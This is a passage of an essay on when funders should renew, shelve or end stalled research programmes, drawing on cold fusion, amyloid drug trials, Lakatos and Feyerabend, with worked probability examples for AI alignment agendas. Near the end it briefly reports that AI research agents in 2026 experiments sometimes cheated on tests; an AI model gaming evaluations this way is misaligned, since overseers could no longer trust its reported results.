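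The programme did produce nine peer-reviewed papers and three preprints, according to University of Maryland's *Scientists revisit cold case cold fusion*, and the team learned more about metals that contain a lot of hydrogen. This work led towards an experiment that a hurried reader could mistake for a vindication. In 2025 Berlinguette's group at the University of British Columbia described a bench-top accelerator that fires a beam of deuterium ions into palladium, where some of them fuse with deuterium already in the metal. When the researchers also used an electrical cell to push more deuterium into the palladium, the fusion rate rose by 15%, give or take 2%, according to the preprint *Electrochemically-enhanced nuclear fusion of deuterium*.

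University of British Columbia's *Researchers use electrochemistry to boost nuclear fusion rates* (2025) presents this as a demonstration that electrochemistry can increase fusion in a solid metal. Fleischmann and Pons had claimed that electrochemistry could start fusion by itself, which the experiment doesn't show. The accelerator gives the ions the energy to fuse, and electrochemistry adds deuterium to the target, so the ions have more to hit. According to Nature Asia, the fusion releases about a billionth of a watt, while the machine uses 15 watts. Physics World's *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) describes it as unlikely to lead to a new source of energy.

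A funder may reasonably be pleased with such a by-product. But anyone judging the core idea should write down what it claimed before counting later discoveries in its favour. Otherwise, almost any competent research on palladium will seem to support cold fusion.

### Drugs against amyloid

Since the early 1990s many researchers have thought that Alzheimer's disease begins when a protein fragment called amyloid builds up into plaques in the brain. Drug companies developed antibodies against amyloid, but the early ones did not help patients. In 2011 Reisa Sperling, Clifford Jack and Paul Aisen argued in "Testing the Right Target and Right Drug at the Right Stage" that amyloid starts to build up many years before symptoms appear, so the trials may have treated people too late.

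Solanezumab, one of these antibodies, had failed in people who already had dementia. The A4 trial tested it at an earlier stage, in people aged 65 to 85 who had raised amyloid on brain scans but no symptoms. The 1,169 participants received either the drug or a placebo for about four and a half years. Sperling and her colleagues reported in 2023 that scores on a set of memory and thinking tests had fallen by 1.43 points in the treated group and 1.13 in the placebo group, a difference that could easily have been chance.

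Defenders of the amyloid theory had another explanation. Solanezumab attaches to loose amyloid and doesn't clear existing plaques, and amyloid continued to build up in both groups during the trial, only a little more slowly in people on the drug. If too little removal was the problem, antibodies that stripped out the plaques should slow the disease. Four such drugs went into large trials in people with early symptoms. The makers of one, aducanumab, stopped its two trials early in 2019. When they analysed the data further, one trial seemed to show a small benefit and the other did not. For the other three drugs, researchers measured amyloid in centiloids, a scale on which healthy young people average 0 and typical Alzheimer's patients average 100. They measured the disease on an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning:

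| Drug | When given | Amyloid compared with placebo | Worsening compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solanezumab (A4) | Before symptoms | 8 centiloids lower | No slowing, on a different scale |
| Gantenerumab, two trials | Early symptoms | 66 and 56 centiloids lower | 0.31 and 0.19 points less, which could be chance |
| Lecanemab | Early symptoms | 59 centiloids lower | 0.45 points less (27%) |
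| Donanemab | Early symptoms | About 86 centiloids lower | 0.70 points less (29%) |

The prediction came true for lecanemab and donanemab, so the excuse that earlier drugs had removed too little plaque was a good one. Gantenerumab makes the success less impressive, because it removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab without clearly slowing the disease. Its defenders can say that it worked too slowly, or that the trials missed a small benefit. Citing only lecanemab and donanemab leaves out the two of the four drugs that had weaker results.

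Doctors also disagree about whether patients would notice the benefit. One group of researchers estimated in 2019 that the smallest meaningful change on the 18-point scale is about 1 point for people with mild impairment and about 1.6 points for those with mild dementia. Lecanemab's benefit of 0.45 points is well below both. But the placebo group in that trial worsened by only 1.66 points in 18 months, so a drug would have had to prevent about 60% of the decline to make a difference of 1 point. The thresholds also describe changes in one person and may not apply to an average difference between two groups.

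The drugs can also cause brain swelling. Scans showed it in 12.6% of people on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, against about 2% on placebo, though most had no symptoms. In June 2025 NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund, recommended against both drugs in its final draft guidance. It accepted that they delay the move from mild to moderate disease by about four to six months on average, but thought this benefit too small to justify the price.

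Two suspected faults, a weak drug and late treatment, give four combinations to test. Weak drugs given late failed, and so did solanezumab, a weak drug, when the A4 trial gave it early. Strong drugs given late have helped a little. The AHEAD 3-45 trial began testing a strong drug given early in 2020, by giving lecanemab to people with amyloid but no symptoms. A4 showed that earlier treatment was not enough to rescue solanezumab, but it did not rule out the claim that doctors treat people too late. If a strong drug given early also fails, defenders will need a new explanation. Someone assessing an alignment agenda can list the combinations in the same way when its supporters blame, for instance, both a small model and a short grant.

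### Why four cases give no success rate

One clear success among these four programmes doesn't mean that neglected ideas have a 25% chance of succeeding. The cases are included because they are well documented, and people don't document programmes at random. Suppose that 100 neglected programmes get the resources they asked for and ten succeed. If historians write about nine of the successes and only five of the 90 failures, a reader will see nine successes in 14 cases and estimate a success rate of 64%, when the real rate is 10%. But historians are also drawn to spectacular failures such as cold fusion, so nobody can say whether the published cases overstate or understate the success rate, or by how much.

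The evidence leaves out programmes that never got the resources they asked for. Funders usually choose the programmes they think most promising, so even a complete record of the programmes that got resources would be a poor guide to the rest. To get a better estimate, someone would have to list every programme whose supporters made such an appeal in, say, 2010, before looking up what became of any of them. Nobody appears to have done this for AI alignment, and the field is so young that the list would be short.

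Social programmes offer a rough comparison, because evaluators have examined many of them. Rossi (1978), in *Issues in the Evaluation of Human Services Delivery*, observed that most are ineffective or marginal when properly evaluated. These programmes had received money and staff and had reached the people they were meant for, at least on paper. Their record is a reason to doubt that a plausible plan will usually work once it is funded.

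The comparison is still weak. Rossi was writing about services that one person delivers to another, such as counselling. He thought that the theories behind them were often deficient, and that staff often changed the services so much that the intended effect disappeared. A research agenda can have a deficient theory too, but it doesn't have to work again with every new client. Once someone finds a proof or a training method that works, others can copy it, so a single success after many failures may justify the whole effort. An evaluator who averaged the results of every neural network project between 1969 and 2011 would probably have called the programme marginal.

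## Deciding whether to fund, shelve or end a stalled agenda

Funders don't reliably know how often neglected programmes succeed, but they still have to decide whether to renew a stalled agenda's grant. Even if a funder applies Lakatos's test and finds the agenda degenerating, it is hard to say what that finding justifies doing.

### What a verdict of "degenerating" permits

In *Consolations for the Specialist*, Feyerabend called Lakatos's standard a "verbal ornament" because it has no time limit. But he argued that a limit would only raise the question of why supporters should not wait a little longer, much the same objection Lakatos had made against rejecting theories at once.

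The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma in applying Lakatos's test. If foundations use it to stop funding degenerating programmes, they will end some that would have recovered. If it only lets people call a programme degenerating, without requiring anyone to act, it hardly differs from Feyerabend's slogan "Anything goes".

Lakatos answered that he offered appraisal, not advice. In an essay on the history of science, he wrote that a person may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, but must not deny its poor public record. He argued that playing a risky game is rational and that "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Motterlini (2002) quotes him telling his critics even more firmly that he could judge what scientists had done but had no wish to tell them where to look for progress. When he was younger,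 Lakatos had believed that a programme reaches a natural saturation point, after which scientists should reject it, but he later denied that any such point exists.

In the same essay, however, he wrote that supporters of a degenerating programme can, for the most part, stick to it only in private. He said journal editors should refuse their papers, which will generally repeat the old position or explain away awkward evidence by adjusting the language. He added, "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." In a footnote, he wrote that these decisions require common sense, that people may dispute them, and that appeal must be possible.

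These statements are partly compatible, because a researcher's freedom to continue doesn't oblige anyone to pay him. But that freedom is more useful to a mathematician, who can keep working on an unpopular idea while teaching, than to a team that can't continue without money to train large models. The advice to editors is harder to defend, because Lakatos also wanted the scores of rival programmes displayed publicly. If editors refuse every paper from a degenerating programme, they will also refuse reports of its failed trials, which are the most useful part of its record.

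Lakatos died in February 1974 without publishing the full reply to Feyerabend he had planned. Motterlini (2013) describes him as contesting each of Feyerabend's views in their letters until his last days. The Stanford entry reports plenty of threats in those letters to take Feyerabend to pieces, but no answer to the dilemma, which it describes as still an open problem.

Alan Musgrave tried to answer on Lakatos's behalf in 1976. He held that a methodology should give scientists advice as well as judge their work. *Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (1978) challenged the premises of his argument, though its author did not reject methodological advice altogether.

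Advice does less damage when it is addressed to a whole field rather than to each researcher. Funders can put most of their money into progressive programmes and keep a little for degenerating ones, so that a programme that gets a bad verdict receives less money but can continue. They still have to decide how much it should get.

### A verdict that lasted thirteen years

One of Lakatos's own followers provided an example of the danger that Feyerabend described. In 1974 Peter Urbach compared two research programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in average IQ scores. The environmentalist programme attributed the differences to people's circumstances, and the hereditarian programme to inheritance. Urbach judged the environmentalist programme to be degenerating compared with its rival.

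Lakatos had encouraged the paper and collaborated on it, so his agreement was hardly independent. In *Lakatos, Reason and History*, Forrai quotes a passage in which Lakatos named environmentalist theories of intelligence, along with medieval science and the particle physics of his day, as work that might turn out not to meet proper standards.

In 1987 James Flynn reported very large rises in IQ scores from one generation to the next in fourteen countries. The people with the higher scores were the children or grandchildren of the people with the lower ones, so inheritance could not explain the difference. According to the Stanford entry, this put the supposedly degenerating programme in the lead. (Rises between generations show that environment can produce differences this large. They don't by themselves settle what causes a particular difference between groups living at the same time.)

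Urbach may have described the evidence of 1974 correctly, since Lakatos's theory allows a programme's status to reverse later. But calling a programme "degenerating" summarises its record so far, and a funder needs to estimate what the next grant will achieve.

### One large trial or five small ones

Suppose a foundation has $5 million for an agenda that has already failed in five weak, independent trials. On the figures used earlier, those failures lower belief in the core idea from 0.5 to 0.29. The foundation can pay for one large trial with a 90% chance of being adequate (a = 0.9) or five more $1 million trials, each with a 20% chance (a = 0.2). As before, a true idea succeeds in 80% of adequate trials (s = 0.8).

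The large trial succeeds only if the idea is true, the trial is adequate and the idea then delivers:

0.29 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.21

A true idea fails in one weak trial with probability 0.84, and in all five with probability 0.84⁵, or about 0.42. So the chance of at least one success is:

0.29 × (1 − 0.42) = 0.17

The update formula gives the foundation's belief if everything fails:

| How the $5 million is spent | Chance of success | Belief after failure |
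|---|---|---|
| One large trial | 21% | 0.10 |
| Five small trials, independent | 17% | 0.15 |
| Five small trials with one shared obstacle | 6% | 0.25 |

The large trial is more likely to succeed than the small trials, and its failure would be more informative. Its advantage is much greater if the small trials would all face the same obstacle, such as a model that is too small.

This result depends heavily on the 0.9. The large trial beats five independent small ones only if its chance of being adequate is above about 0.73. If spending five times as much raises that chance only from 0.2 to 0.6, the large trial has a 14% chance of success and the small ones are the better choice. The foundation should therefore ask what the extra $4 million would buy. If the team lacks a method, as Prout's followers did, a larger trial may be no more adequate than a small one.

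With small trials, the foundation can stop paying after the first success, but success is unlikely enough that this would save only about $400,000 on average.

The same arithmetic can explain why supporters should not wait a little longer. If the foundation would pay up to $50 million for a certain success, a $5 million trial is worth funding when its chance of success is above 10%. The chance is 21% before the large trial and about 8% for a repeat after it has failed, so the foundation should pay once and then stop. A foundation that valued success at $100 million would pay for a second attempt before stopping. Neither has to claim that the idea is false in order to stop, since a belief of 0.10 is far from refuting it.

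Supporters of an alignment agenda may reply that success would be worth far more than $100 million because it might prevent a catastrophe. But if the foundation values success highly enough, almost any chance of it justifies spending $5 million, and the foundation would never stop funding the agenda.

### When a rival wants the same money

Rival alignment agendas are meant to prevent the same catastrophe, so placing a very high value on success is an argument for funding them too. The foundation needs to know where its money would do the most good.

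Suppose a rival agenda is untested, the foundation's belief in the rival's core idea is 0.5, and an equally good trial of the agenda would cost $5 million. That trial would have a 36% chance of success, compared with 21% for the stalled agenda. If the foundation can afford only one trial, it should choose the rival unless success for the stalled agenda would be worth at least 1.7 times as much.

With $10 million, the foundation could pay for two trials of the rival, which together have a 46% chance of at least one success, or for one trial of each agenda, which have a 50% chance. A second trial of the rival matters only if the first has failed, and by then belief in the rival has dropped to 0.22, below the stalled agenda's 0.29. So the foundation should try the rival first and then turn to the stalled agenda. (This assumes that the two core ideas are true or false independently. If both require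 a model's goals to be readable, a failure of the rival also counts against the stalled agenda.)

Lakatos likewise held that scientists can eliminate a programme, or "shelve" it, when a rival progressively explains more. On his account, each new fact that a rival programme predicts is an anomaly for its competitor, which is degenerating by definition if its supporters can explain the fact only afterwards. A funder should therefore repeat the comparison whenever researchers on a rival agenda report a substantial result, even if the stalled agenda itself has not changed.

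### A fair last trial

If the foundation pays for the large trial, it should sign an agreement with the agenda's defenders before the work starts, so that both sides will accept a failure as evidence.

The agreement first lists what the trial needs. For the goal-reading tool, this might be six researchers for two years at $250,000 a year each, plus 200 models with planted goals at $10,000 each, for a total of $5 million. The defenders either confirm in writing that this would probably be enough or name a sum that would be. If no funder will pay that sum, the trial doesn't take place, and the public record should list lack of funding as the reason, not failure of the idea.

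The defenders also approve the team members by name, so that they can't say afterwards that the wrong people tried. The team can include sceptics. Lakatos recalled that Newton developed Descartes's theory of vortices, in which a whirling fluid carries the planets round the Sun, to show that it contradicted Kepler's laws. Lakatos thought such work especially useful when a programme is vague and its opponents want to make it more precise. A sceptic on the goal-reading team might be the first to turn a vague claim into a test. But the defenders should choose the leader, or they may suspect sabotage.

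The foundation can release the money in stages, as the defenders' own predictions come true:

| Month | Result due | Money released |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Signed agreement | $1 million |
| 6 | The tool finds an unknown planted goal in a toy model | $1.5 million |
| 14 | It finds at least four of ten goals in mid-sized models | $2.5 million |
| 24 | It finds at least eight of ten | None |

If the tool can't find a goal even in a toy model, the foundation keeps $4 million. But funding in stages can also end the trial of a sound idea that is running late, and Lakatos warned against demanding progress at every step. The agreement could allow the team one three-month extension for any deadline.

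Somebody outside the agenda has to judge the result. The leading alignment researchers disagree with one another, so a foundation can't simply leave the judgement to them. Lakatos objected to relying on a scientific elite partly because an elite can be divided. Forrai replies that people can suspend judgement until the experts have settled the matter, which is reasonable for a philosopher but not for a foundation that has to decide whether to renew a grant. Lakatos preferred explicit rules that could guide a lay jury. The agreement provides some, and someone with no opinion about alignment can check whether the tool found eight goals.

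Deciding whether the trial was adequate takes more judgement, so the judge should do this before anyone reveals the final score. If the machines were down for five months, she can declare the trial void, and she would have to void it even if the tool had found every goal. Once she has declared the trial adequate and the score is public, the losing side can appeal once, on grounds listed in the agreement.

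The foundation publishes the agreement at the start and the result at the end, whatever it is. If the team thinks its method would be dangerous in the wrong hands, it can keep the method private and still publish the requirements, the dates and the score.

None of this can force the defenders to change their minds, but if the trial fails and they then say it needed $30 million, they will be contradicting a document they signed. The trial is "last" only in that this foundation will not pay for another. The defenders can still approach other funders, who will be able to read the trial's result.

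### Shelving an agenda with a record

If the last trial fails, or nobody can afford one, the foundation must either end the agenda or shelve it. It should end an agenda if a proof or a good trial has contradicted the core idea, or if someone has solved the problem another way. Astronomers, for example, had no reason to keep a plan for resuming the search for Vulcan after general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. In most other cases the foundation should shelve the agenda, which means it stops paying for the work but makes it easy for someone else to resume.

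The main work in shelving is writing a record of what the team tried, why it stopped and what would justify reopening the agenda. The record should include the versions of the core idea, the code, the data and the failed experiments, in enough detail for a stranger to repeat the last experiment.

The reasons for stopping should include the embarrassing ones. Feyerabend pointed out that most scientists may change direction for reasons that have little to do with argument, such as when an influential person dies without leaving a strong school behind, a public figure changes his mind, or younger people can't be bothered to follow their elders. If the goal-reading team stopped because the only person who understood its training code took another job, its failure is weak evidence about whether goals are readable. A successor needs to know this, but the team may well leave it out of a final report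 to a funder.

The conditions for reopening a shelved agenda should describe events that an outsider could recognise. The goal-reading agenda might be reopened if the cost of training a mid-sized model falls to a tenth of what it is now, or if another group finds that planting a goal changes the same components in two unrelated models. Suppose a funder had shelved environmental research on IQ in 1974 and written, "Reopen this if average scores change greatly between generations." Flynn's results would have met that condition thirteen years later.

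That example relies on hindsight, and people often can't foresee which discovery will matter. Prout's programme depended on a discovery that came out of other work. So the record also needs regular review, perhaps every three years, and a reader from a neighbouring field who may notice something the original team would have missed.

Two researchers could probably write such a record in a month. At the salaries assumed above, this would cost about $42,000, less than 1% of the cost of the large trial. The foundation should include the money in the original grant, because a team that has just lost its funding will be busy looking for jobs.

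A record can't preserve everything, since some skills survive only in people who keep using them. Neural networks recovered partly because a few researchers kept working on them while most of the field preferred other methods. For $250,000 a year, a foundation could keep one researcher on a shelved agenda, which would maintain some of the skill and give anyone who reopened the work someone to consult. Whether that is worth the money depends on how hard the skill would be to relearn.

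### Cheap trials by AI agents

AI systems that do research may make some of these decisions easier. The agents in Chen and colleagues' 2026 study at Anthropic cost far less than human researchers. At similar prices, a foundation could test a stalled agenda many times before committing $5 million to it.

Cheap attempts are not independent, however. Suppose the foundation spends $20,000 on a hundred attempts by agents that all run on the same AI model, and there is a 20% chance that this model can test the idea properly. If it can't, all hundred attempts will be inadequate. With a 0.29 probability that the idea works, the chance of a success is at most about 6% (0.2 × 0.29), and a thousand attempts would not raise that limit.

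Even so, a 6% chance of success for $20,000 is far better value than a 21% chance for $5 million. If the agents fail, belief in the idea falls only to 0.25, and a large trial run by people still has an 18% chance of success. So the foundation should usually try the agents first, but should not count their failure as the fair last trial.

Agents also reduce only some of the costs. In the budget for the goal-reading tool, $3 million pays for researchers and $2 million for training models. Agents might do much of the researchers' work, but training the models costs the same whoever designs the experiments. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study mostly worked with small models. Cheaper labour will do little to help supporters who say their agenda failed because it never had access to large ones.

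The goal-reading tool suits agents well, because whoever plants a goal knows the right answer and a program can score the results. The judge would still need to hold back a secret test, since agents in the 2026 experiments sometimes cheated. A mathematical agenda is harder to test this way. A program can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether a definition captures what the founders meant by a system that never resists being switched off. People would have to assess the agents' definitions themselves, and the 2026 experiments give little guidance on how reliably they would do so.

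AI agents may be most useful for shelved agendas. If the record includes working code and a scoring program, a foundation can rerun the trial for a few thousand dollars whenever a much better AI model comes out. Each rerun gives more information than another hundred attempts with the old model, because the new one may succeed where the old one could not. The agenda's defenders should state in advance which results from agents they would accept, because otherwise they can blame every failure on the agents.
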